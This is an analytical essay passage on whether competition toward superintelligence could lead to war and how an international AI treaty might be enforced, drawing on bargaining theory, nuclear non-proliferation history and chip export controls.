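*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war in the period before one state builds it. It attributes this risk more to the commitment problem than to states misleading each other about their strength. The risk depends heavily on how much damage a war would do. In the example, the declining state attacks only if the damage it suffers from war is less than 4, or 40% of everything at stake. Most governments would expect far more damage than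 that from a nuclear exchange. A preventive war is therefore most tempting to a government that thinks it can keep the fighting small or that it will not survive its rival's victory.

A state that fears falling behind permanently has a reason to strike that it would not have over a minor breach, which makes a treaty's threat of force more believable. As a rival's AI project nears completion, the threat therefore becomes more credible and war becomes more likely.

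Fearon also describes how a rising state can avoid an attack by limiting its new strength or transferring some of it to its rival. For this reason, European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. A treaty that stops both sides short of superintelligence limits their new strength. Plan A, which requires companies to publish their research methods, comes closer to transferring it.

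### Attacking on suspicion

In Fearon's example, both states can see the change in power coming. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, study what happens when a state chooses whether to arm and may be able to hide it. If arming is perfectly visible, the threat of a preventive war deters it and peace holds. If arming can be hidden, the state may be tempted to finish before its rivals find out. The rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence, and may attack a state that was not arming.

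For example, suppose a rival's secret project would do a state 100 units of harm if it succeeded, and a strike certain to stop it would do the state 30 units of harm. The state gains by striking whenever it thinks the project is more than 30% likely to exist. If it strikes when it thinks the likelihood is just above 30%, about seven in ten of its strikes will hit a country with no such project.

Inspections can prevent many of these mistakes. Suppose the state starts out 50% sure that a secret project exists, which is enough to make it strike, and that inspectors would find such a project 60% of the time. If they find nothing, the state's suspicion falls to 29%, just below the level at which it would strike. If they would find a project 90% of the time and still find nothing, its suspicion falls to 9%. Inspections therefore also protect innocent states, which gives a government that intends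 to comply a reason to accept them.

Weapons that bring smaller losses for the attacker have the opposite effect. If a state could stop the same project with a cyberattack and lose only 5 by doing so, it would gain by attacking whenever its suspicion was above 5%. Of the attacks made at 5% suspicion, 19 in 20 would hit an innocent target. Because the attacker loses little, cyber sabotage is a believable threat, but a nervous government is also more likely to use it by mistake.

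### Who would bear the cost?

If one member stops a dangerous project with a strike, every member benefits, but the attacker faces most of the retaliation, so each member would rather another did it. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma.

In the first example, a state acting alone against a project with a danger of 60 would remove 30 of that danger and lose 20 by striking, for a net gain of 10. Suppose several members are in this position and choose without consulting each other. If they all behave alike, each strikes with a probability that leaves the others indifferent between striking and waiting.

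| Members able to strike | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 44% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 10 | 64% |

A larger coalition is therefore not necessarily more frightening. The members could solve the problem by agreeing in advance who will act and how to share the burden, including how to help a member that suffers retaliation. Both draft treaties let any member strike, so no single government can block action, but neither treaty obliges anyone to act.

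If the violator is the United States or China, the other is probably the only country strong enough to strike. This avoids the volunteer's dilemma, in which each country waits for another to act, but it leaves enforcement to the violator's main rival, whose promises the violator has most reason to doubt. A neutral country's promise to stop would be more believable, but its threat to attack would be less so.

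Sanctions, by contrast, work best if many countries join in. But a country that depends on trade with the violator may keep trading and hope that the others' sanctions will be enough.

### Small steps and scattered sites

A violator can also advance in steps too small to justify a strike. Schelling calls this salami tactics and gives the example of a child told not to go in the water, who sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then starts to wade. Similarly, a developer might slightly exceed a training limit, blame a counting error, and go a little further next time.

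If each step adds 6 to the danger, a strike that removes half of that spares the enforcing state 3 units of harm but causes it 20, so no single step justifies a strike. A strike becomes worthwhile only when the total danger passes 40, at the seventh step, and by then the violator may be close to finishing. A state that took the first step as proof that the rest would follow might strike at once, but it would risk a war over what could be an honest counting error.

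Supporters of enforcement reply that clear limits and graded penalties can deal with small steps. A threatened penalty is believable even over a minor breach if it would barely hurt the country imposing it. In June 1945 French troops occupied part of northern Italy against American wishes, and their leaders said they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. Rather than attack, President Truman told General de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until the troops left, and they did. But France depended completely on those supplies, while China is building up its own chip industry.

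Schelling suggests a reputation for occasionally overreacting as another remedy. If a violator cannot tell which small step will bring a harsh response, it may not take any. That might work between states that can survive each other's mistakes, but it seems reckless between nuclear powers.

The threat of bombing also encourages a violator to divide its project among several sites or put them underground. If a strike has an 80% chance of destroying each site, and the project survives unless every site is destroyed, the chance of stopping it falls from 80% with one site to 33% with five and 11% with ten. If the ten sites held 10,000 chips each, each would also be near the size at which satellites start to miss data centres.

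However, training one model across distant sites is more difficult, and every extra site gives spies another way in. Katzke and Futerman observe that the extreme security needed to keep spies out would probably concentrate a project in fewer places, where a single attack could do more damage. A state may therefore have to choose between protecting its project from theft and from bombing.

### The argument over mutual sabotage

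These difficulties apply more strongly to the plan that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed, in which rivals deter each other by threatening sabotage without a treaty. AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* briefly makes the case for it. A state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it and be able to undermine its rivals' security, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Its rivals are in danger either way, so they have good reason to threaten sabotage, and the threat alone may be enough to deter it.

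This is a strong argument about motive, but it rests partly on the claim that superintelligence leads to world domination. Peter Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists that claim as the first step in the plan's reasoning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts about the claim weaken the argument, though rivals would still have some reason to fear a loss of control.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes the common criticism that a rival's progress in AI is hard to observe. That makes both of Debs and Monteiro's dangers more likely, since a state may finish its project unnoticed or be attacked over a project that does not exist. Without a treaty, rivals also lack inspectors who could check what a state is building.

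*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* claims that mutual sabotage never settles into a Nash equilibrium and that the uncertainty it creates makes miscalculation more likely. The first claim seems too strong. If each side is likely enough to notice the other's bid for dominance, and gains by stopping it, then neither side gains by making a bid, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. The second claim is harder to dismiss, because the two sides have never agreed on what counts as a bid for dominance.

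In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that threats of sabotage are likely in any case, and that the right stabilising measures could turn them into a system of deterrence. On this view, the critics are comparing mutual sabotage with a peaceful alternative that does not exist.

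The reply is fairly persuasive, but it also supports the case for a treaty. Inspections, a defined limit and a fixed procedure for accusations would all be stabilising, and they are easier to arrange by agreement. A state that threatens cyber sabotage also cannot show its rival how it would break into a data centre without helping the rival fix the vulnerability, so the rival may not believe that the attack would work. A treaty could help by providing for an agreed kill switch, which would not have to stay secret.

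### Would a race lead to the same war?

An attack could also happen without a treaty. Katzke and Futerman expect a race to give the state that is behind a motive to strike, and they cite a war game about such a race in which the states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence, because players in a war game do not suffer the losses of a real war.

Katzke and Futerman think that once leaders understood the danger of war, a treaty would need little explicit enforcement. Fearon is similarly optimistic about trust dilemmas, and doubts that two states would have trouble cooperating if coordination were their only problem. But a shift in power also creates a commitment problem, which talking does not solve. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake.

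Some people say that no state would dare to bomb a nuclear rival, and others say that a race would end in such an attack. They cannot both be entirely right. If no state would attack, the treaty's threat is empty, but a race is also less likely to cause a war. A state willing to attack would make a race dangerous, but it would also make the treaty's threat credible.

The threat is most dangerous when rivals are only moderately likely to carry it out. A state that thinks its survival is at stake complies only if its chance of being caught and punished is above 71%. If its rivals are certain to detect a violation but only 40% likely to strike, it cheats anyway, and there is a 40% risk of an attack. A treaty that raised the chance of a strike from 10% to 40% would therefore make war four times as likely without stopping the violation. Raising the chance to 80% might prevent both the violation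 and the war.

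## What happened when force was used to enforce arms limits?

Since 1942, governments have bombed, sabotaged and invaded other countries to keep them from getting weapons. They have also let some serious violations go unpunished. Most of the evidence concerns nuclear weapons, because governments have rarely used force to enforce limits on other arms.

### A violation that nobody punished

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian medical research.

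In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a violation but could not demand an inspection, and no state threatened force. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, but Russia never opened its military laboratories to foreign experts.

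This is discouraging for anyone who relies on whistleblowers. In the earlier example of a secret AI project, each staff member had a 0.5% chance of exposing it in any year. If 30,000 people had worked on the Soviet programme for 15 years, there would have been more than 2,000 whistleblowers at that rate, but the West got only a handful. Most staff knew little beyond their own task, and the Soviet state made it very hard to leave. A project in a more open country would probably leak sooner.

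### Iraq, from Osirak to the invasion

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which forbids most of its members to build nuclear weapons but lets them run reactors under inspection. Osirak, a research reactor that France supplied, was therefore legal. Israel feared that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. Israeli jets destroyed the reactor on 7 June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*.

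In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer draws on new Iraqi sources and finds that the raid on Osirak led Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons programme, but also forced it to take a slower and more difficult technical route. Ten years later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Her 2011 policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq meant to use Osirak to gain know-how for a later reactor, not to make plutonium for weapons.

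Other accounts broadly agree. Saddam committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*. The Duelfer Report, the American investigation of Iraq's weapons published in 2004, concluded that losing the reactor had pushed Iraq into secret uranium enrichment by the mid-1980s, as Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005) notes.

It seems too strong to claim that the raid sped up Iraq's nuclear programme. Its defenders can point out that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991 and that France refused to resume its help with the programme. Nobody knows how fast Iraq would have moved without the raid, and the long war with Iran gave Saddam another reason to want a bomb. There is better evidence that the raid made Iraq more determined to build a bomb and made its programme harder to detect.

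During the 1991 Gulf War the United States bombed many Iraqi nuclear sites, but bombs often missed, and some facilities escaped because the Americans did not know about them. The ceasefire required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to admit UN inspectors. Iraq hid its uranium enrichment equipment until inspectors found it, and it denied having made biological weapons until 1995. In January 1993 the United States fired missiles at an enrichment plant to punish Iraq for obstructing inspections. Inspectors eventually destroyed more of Iraq's banned weapons than the wartime bombing had, though Iraq would hardly have let them in without losing the war.

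In December 1998, after Iraq stopped cooperating, the inspectors left and the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days. Fuhrmann finds that only one of the targets was relevant to the nuclear programme. The inspectors stayed away for almost four years, and outside governments had to guess what Iraq was doing.

Iraq readmitted weapons inspectors in November 2002, with the United States threatening to invade. The inspectors found no stockpiles of forbidden weapons, but the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. Investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed most of its chemical and biological stockpiles in 1991. Iraq had kept poor records of the destruction, and Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons. The war and its aftermath killed well over 100,000 people.

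Threats of force helped inspectors get into Iraq, but the 1998 strikes kept them out. The 2003 invasion punished a state that no longer had the banned weapons, which gave other governments a reason to doubt that complying would keep them safe.

### Syria's reactor

*Seeking the Bomb* describes Syria as an NPT member in otherwise good standing when it secretly built a reactor at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy but declined because he feared "severe blowback" from attacking a country without warning, so Israel bombed the reactor itself in September 2007. Syria did not retaliate, and few foreign leaders condemned the raid. Syria then bulldozed the site, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more.

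Israel's strike on Syria's reactor is probably the clearest success for force. No evidence has emerged that Syria rebuilt the reactor, and Islamic State later captured the surrounding area. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because the project depended on one building and foreign engineers, and Syria was much weaker than Israel. The civil war that began in 2011 also makes it impossible to know whether Syria would otherwise have tried again.

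### Iran

Iran is an NPT member too. The treaty allows it to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, but it must declare the work to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check compliance. Exiles exposed an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and Iran revealed another near Qom in 2009. The Security Council ordered Iran to stop enriching and imposed sanctions.

Around 2009 and 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet damaged centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at Natanz in Iran. Most analysts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel. Outside estimates put the loss at about 1,000 centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and had installed about 19,000 by 2015.

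Under the nuclear deal of 2015, Iran cut that number to about 6,000, limited enrichment to 3.67%, gave up nearly all its enriched uranium and accepted much closer inspection. In return, other countries lifted many of their sanctions. American officials estimated that the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year. Inspectors could check that Iran was keeping to these limits, which nobody could do after a bombing. The threat of force may still have played a part in the deal, since Israel had openly called for strikes and President Obama had said that all options were on the table.

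President Trump abandoned the deal in 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. Iran began exceeding the limits a year later. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the 90% needed for a bomb, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a weapon.

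On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States then joined the bombing.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, 2026). In October 2026 the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, said the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged sites. But inspectors have not been back to them, and the agency does not know where the uranium enriched to 60% is. If Iran enriched it further, it could be enough for up to ten bombs (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA*, 2026). The agency also doesn't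 know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

A second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. After a ceasefire in April, the United States and Iran negotiated a memorandum in June. It required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, and it waived sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) explains that the agreement soon collapsed in a dispute over the Strait of Hormuz, which used to carry about a fifth of the world's oil. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council.

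In November Iran's deputy foreign minister refused to admit inspectors to the damaged sites until the war had permanently ended. He suggested that the agency probably wanted to learn how well American weapons had worked. By early December the United States was blockading Iranian ports and Iran was keeping the strait closed. Trump said he no longer needed an agreement (CBS News, *Iran vows to break stalemate in 9-month war*). He then said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes (CBS News, *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*). President Pezeshkian said that Iran was ready to talk but that the people who claimed to want dialogue had attacked it three times (Newsit, *Ιράν σε ΗΠΑ*, 2026).

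Supporters of the strikes can fairly say that Iran has lost its main plants and has no known bomb. The strikes probably delayed an Iranian bomb, but they also ended the inspections that could have shown by how much. A blockade and the threat of further strikes have not brought the inspectors back.

### The strike the United States did not make

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, which resembled some of the treaties now proposed for AI. An international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work, and no state could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States would have kept its own bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted those bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto, so the plan failed.

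The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic weapons. The US government did not make this threat. In 1947 it had only about a dozen bombs, knew little about where the Soviet project was, and expected the Soviet army to overrun Western Europe if war broke out. Many officials also thought an unprovoked attack would be immoral. American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to need several more years to build a bomb, but it tested its first in August 1949.

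Four decades of rivalry followed, including the Cuban missile crisis, but the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly. Restraint turned out much better than the supporters of an attack on the Soviet Union had feared, partly through luck. This history is less reassuring about superintelligence, because a Soviet bomb could not escape its makers' control and both countries could possess bombs without either one winning.

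### Do strikes delay a weapons programme?

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. It found that peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime attacks caused less delay, because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were.

The evidence on peacetime attacks is very thin. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran’s Nuclear Facilities*, count only two since 1941, the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria. Even if both succeeded, a method that works half the time would succeed twice in a row in a quarter of cases. Israel also chose targets where one building held most of the programme, so the results may not apply to a country with many sites.

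Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's nuclear program is. A country that has barely begun may decide that rebuilding is too expensive. One that already knows how to make bomb material can rebuild faster, and the attack gives its leaders a stronger reason to want a deterrent. She presents this as a plausible hypothesis because there are too few cases to test it.

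In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps doubted that strikes on Iran would work, because it had many sites, perhaps including hidden ones, trained people who could rebuild, and little need for foreign suppliers. Later strikes have partly tested that view. They were right to worry about what bombers might fail to find, but so far inspectors have seen no sign at the damaged sites of the rapid rebuilding that Fuhrmann and Kreps expected. The two had also thought an attack fairly unlikely, partly because Iran and Israel had never fought each other directly, but the two countries did so in 2024.

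Kreps and Fuhrmann also found that the strikes that delayed a nuclear program came well before the country was close to building a bomb. International law gives the least support to an attack at that stage, and an AI treaty would face the same problem.

### Easy treaties and hard ones

Most states keep most of their treaties without any threat of force. Some scholars, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, conclude that enforcement matters little. They think violations usually come from unclear rules or a lack of resources, and that discussion, technical help and openness are better remedies than punishment.

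Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that states mostly sign treaties they would find easy to keep. They compare this to a school orchestra that drops most of its rehearsals but makes no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier music. They judge a treaty by its depth, measured by how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done.

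In one example, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff if they had no agreement. If one cheats on an agreement, the other punishes it by raising its own tariff for some time. An agreement to cut tariffs by 5% needs a punishment lasting two periods. Even if the punishment lasts forever, the largest cut the countries can sustain is about 37%, because the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty as the cuts get deeper.

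SALT I, the US-Soviet agreement of 1972, froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers at roughly its existing level. SALT II would have let each side's nuclear weapons increase by 50–70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s set much stricter limits, and several members cheated. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than Japan had announced, and two American aircraft carriers were also over the limit. The United States missed most of Japan's violations and did little about the ones it knew of.

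START, a later US-Soviet treaty, is harder to explain because it cut nuclear warheads by about 40% without strong enforcement. Downs and colleagues accept that such agreements exist but suspect this one was less demanding than it looks, because the Soviet political system was collapsing and Soviet leaders no longer wanted the same arsenal.

A decades-long halt to superintelligence would require a bigger change from a government that wanted to build it than any of these treaties did. If the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, Downs and colleagues' argument implies that a halt would need very strong enforcement. But they exempt coordination games, so their argument is much weaker if the race is a trust dilemma.

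### What made the Non-Proliferation Treaty work?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the best historical case for an enforced AI treaty. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. In 2026 only nine do, although many more could build them. About 190 states have joined the treaty, and several of them gave up weapons programmes or bombs. Most members never tried to build a bomb, so complying required little of them, but the treaty did restrain countries such as South Korea and Taiwan.

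The treaty does not provide for military strikes. Inspectors report violations to the IAEA's board, which can refer them to the Security Council. Governments have also used several tools outside the treaty, each with mixed results.

| Tool | Where it seems to have helped | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | In 1992 inspectors found signs that North Korea had hidden plutonium | Inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme in the 1980s |
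| Security guarantees | South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on American protection, stopped weapons work under American pressure | Ukraine gave up Soviet warheads in return for assurances in 1994, and Russia later invaded it |
| Supply controls | Iraq lost French help after 1981 | A Pakistani network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea |
| Force | Syria did not rebuild its reactor, as far as anyone knows | Iraq began a secret weapons programme after 1981 |

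The effects of these tools are hard to separate because governments usually combined them. When the United States stopped South Korea's nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s, it threatened to withdraw its protection and pressed France to cancel the sale of a plant for extracting plutonium. The threat to withdraw protection was believable because carrying it out meant doing less for an ally, not starting a war.

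Guarantees and supply controls probably explain more of the treaty's success than force does. Only a few members have had their nuclear sites attacked, and most had no reason to expect it. South Africa built six bombs in secret before joining the treaty. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African nuclear plant, but Washington did not respond positively. South Africa later dismantled the bombs voluntarily, when its wars and political system were ending.

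A successful threat can leave little evidence, because nobody has to carry it out. Libya may be an example, since it gave up its nuclear programme in December 2003, nine months after the invasion of Iraq. But it had also been seeking a deal with the United States for years, and British and American agents had just intercepted a shipment of its centrifuge parts. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, which gave other rulers a reason not to disarm.

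North Korea is a difficult case for both sides. In 1994 the US defence secretary, William Perry, was prepared to risk a war to stop its nuclear programme. The two countries made a deal instead, which froze North Korea's plutonium production for about eight years. Braut-Hegghammer cites that deal as evidence that engagement works better than isolation. But the deal broke down after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

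### How much of this applies to AI?

Supply controls are the nuclear tool most likely to work for AI, because advanced chips come from even fewer factories than nuclear equipment does. Inspection would work less well. Finding uranium enriched to 60% is already a warning sign because it has few civilian uses, whereas a large data centre may be doing ordinary business. The NPT also let members that gave up nuclear weapons keep their nuclear power stations, but an AI halt would take away products that companies expect to sell. A strike on a data centre might also cut off services that civilians use.

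An AI project could also move much faster than a nuclear program. Iraq worked for ten years after Osirak without completing a bomb, which gave other countries many chances to notice and respond. An AI project might need only months, and if it lost its chips, better algorithms would let it restart with fewer. A short delay is still valuable if governments use it to improve safety or reach an agreement.

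Iran's missing uranium suggests that an attacker can destroy enrichment machines and still lose track of the uranium they enriched. A trained AI model is easier to move than uranium, so bombing the data centre where it was trained might not eliminate it.

There are few dangerous AI projects for now, which favours a treaty. But the NPT required much less of the countries best able to enforce it. It let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons, while the proposed AI bans would require the United States and China, the two most powerful members, to accept the same restrictions they imposed on weaker ones.

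The leading AI states have nuclear weapons, unlike Iraq, Syria and Iran. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, by Fuhrmann and Kreps, examines the attacks on nuclear programmes that states carried out or seriously considered from 1941 to 2000. It finds that the prospect of military retaliation did not deter attackers, who accepted serious consequences when they felt threatened enough. This supports the view of the treaty's advocates that a frightened government would use force. But nearly all the countries attacked were unable to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The main exception was Israel. Iraq fired missiles at its Dimona reactor in 1991, but they missed. Kennedy considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test and decided against it. The Soviet Union considered an attack in 1969, when China already had the bomb, but did not carry it out.

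## Could an agreement hold with weaker penalties, or with rewards?

States race partly because coming second is much worse than coming first. If the winner shared its gains, both sides would have less reason to hurry. In the RAND example with c = 1, the winner gets 10, the loser gets 2, and a state that accelerates raises its chance of winning by 20 percentage points. The table shows how the choice changes if the winner gives up part of its prize. The last column shows how confident a state must be that its rival will hold back for holding back to be its own better choice.

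| Winner hands over | Winner keeps | Loser ends up with | Gain from accelerating | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 1.6 | Restraint fails even with full confidence |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 1.2 | Restraint fails even with full confidence |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 0.8 | 80% |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 0.4 | 40% |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 0 | None |

If the winner hands the loser more than 1.5, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma, and if it hands over 3, that dilemma is fairly easy to escape. But a state that is sure its rival will race still does better by racing, unless the two end up with equal shares. The winner may lose less by sharing technology than by sharing money, because it can keep using the technology it shares. If the winner lost nothing by sharing, it would have to raise the loser's payoff above 5.

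However, this is Fearon's commitment problem again, because the winner would have to keep, after the race, a promise it made before it. If each state thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that the winner will hand over 4, the promise is worth the same as a certain transfer of 1, and both still race. A treaty could threaten to punish a winner that kept everything, but a state whose superintelligence could defeat every rival would have little to fear.

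### Sharing discoveries during the race

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary working paper, examines a bargain that starts much earlier. The leader shares some of its discoveries during the race, and in return the laggard gives up the most dangerous line of research.

In the model, two states build up knowledge over time, and neither knows when the next breakthrough will come. Each advance brings immediate benefits, but some new technologies cause accidents that harm both states. The first state to reach "transformative" AI gains a large advantage, and the other suffers a loss.

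Paying the laggard to stay out does not work in this model. If the leader pays a lump sum, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once the laggard is too far behind to catch up. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal. If the leader shares knowledge instead, the laggard stays close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks the agreement, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honour it. The laggard also learns about as quickly as it would have on its own, spends less, and avoids repeating the leader's mistakes.

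Whether an agreement can hold depends a good deal on how far one state is behind the other. If the early benefits of AI are small, a laggard that is far enough behind may agree to stay out of the race. If those benefits are larger and winning is worth a lot, the laggard has to be close enough to force the leader to bargain. In some cases the gap must be neither too large nor too small.

Stafford and Trager find that these bargains can survive even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly, partly because a leader that hides a discovery usually gives up the income from products based on it. This seems less reassuring now that AI companies use unreleased models for their own research, since a hidden discovery could still speed up the leader's work.

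The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain, in which members that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. Stafford and Trager think this was an important reason countries such as Egypt and Ukraine gave up the bomb, though critics worry that the help also spread weapons technology. That worry is greater for AI, because a method that makes a model better at medical research may also make it better at everything else.

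A bargain of this kind could slow a race between a leader and a fairly close follower without any threat of force, because the follower threatens only to resume racing. But the leader still builds transformative AI, so the bargain does not remove the danger of losing control of it. The follower's threat also weakens as the leader nears completion, because one last secret discovery might then be enough for the leader to win.

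American policy currently takes the opposite approach. Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead over China as large as possible so they have time to slow down safely. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones in evaluations over the past year, but Americans still describe China as catching up. If Qian is right that this perception is mainly anxiety, a bigger lead will not bring a slowdown. In Stafford and Trager's model, it could also make a bargain harder to reach.

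### Cutting off chips and trade

Sanctions hurt less than an air strike, but governments are much more willing to impose them. Suppose inspectors detect 80% of violations, and other states would follow through on a detected violation 30% of the time if the penalty is a strike and 90% of the time if it is sanctions. A violator then faces a 24% chance of a strike under the first treaty, or a 72% chance of sanctions under the second. If cheating gains a state 10 when it goes unpunished, a strike would have to leave it about 32 worse off than if it had complied to deter it, while sanctions would have to leave it only about 4 worse off.

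Ordinary trade sanctions don't stop the project, so the violator may keep its gain. If it does, sanctions must impose a loss of about 14 to deter a gain of 10, and about 139 to deter a gain of 100. They might therefore deter a state that wanted a commercial advantage, but one that expected to win lasting military dominance would probably have to face a stronger threat as well.

Withholding chips is more promising because it slows the project as well as hurting the economy. The United States is best placed to do this because American companies design the leading chips and US allies make them. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 16 November 2026 the US government announced that it would require licences for shipping advanced chips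 to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, as HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports. The aim was to stop Chinese companies from using the chips through data centres in those countries. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt.

Cutting off rented computing power is a better penalty than stopping chip sales, because a cloud company can do this within hours, whereas chips already delivered keep working. But this penalty would not work against a government that trains its models in its own data centres.

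The present controls have a serious flaw as a way of enforcing a treaty. They apply however carefully China develops AI, so China cannot avoid them by complying. Trump has suggested that the United States could sell China Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, but he did not make this depend on anything China might do about safety. The controls also encourage China to make its own chips. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it built up its own industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. If that industry catches up, the United States will lose most of the leverage it gets from the controls.

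The United States could instead reward China for accepting limits that inspectors could check by relaxing its chip export controls, much as the 2015 nuclear deal gave Iran relief from sanctions. However, the extra chips would help China if it later broke the agreement.

China can punish the United States too. It had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers, and the suspension was due to expire in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China's commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures against the new chip rule. Since each country can damage the other's economy, the two could partly enforce a treaty through economic penalties, without a third party. But if both use these measures in ordinary trade disputes, they will have fewer left to punish a violation.

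### Punishing and rewarding developers

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares punishments with rewards in a model of a technology race. The model's rules are much like those of the game that Fernández Domingos and Han later gave human players, in which the unsafe choice was faster but might make the winner lose everything. Developers in the model tend to copy whichever strategy has been doing better.

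In the model, an unsafe developer is s times as fast as a safe one. If the prize is large enough, there are two thresholds for the risk of disaster, 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s). When unsafe developers are 50% faster (s = 1.5), the thresholds are about 33% and 78%.

| Risk of disaster | What is best for the developers together | What spreads without intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Going fast | Going fast |
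| 33% to 78% | Taking precautions | Going fast |
| Above 78% | Taking precautions | Taking precautions |

Only the middle range needs a remedy. Retaliating in kind does not help there, although it did in the repeated games described earlier. A developer that starts safely and then copies its rival falls behind in the first round, so an unsafe rival still wins the prize.

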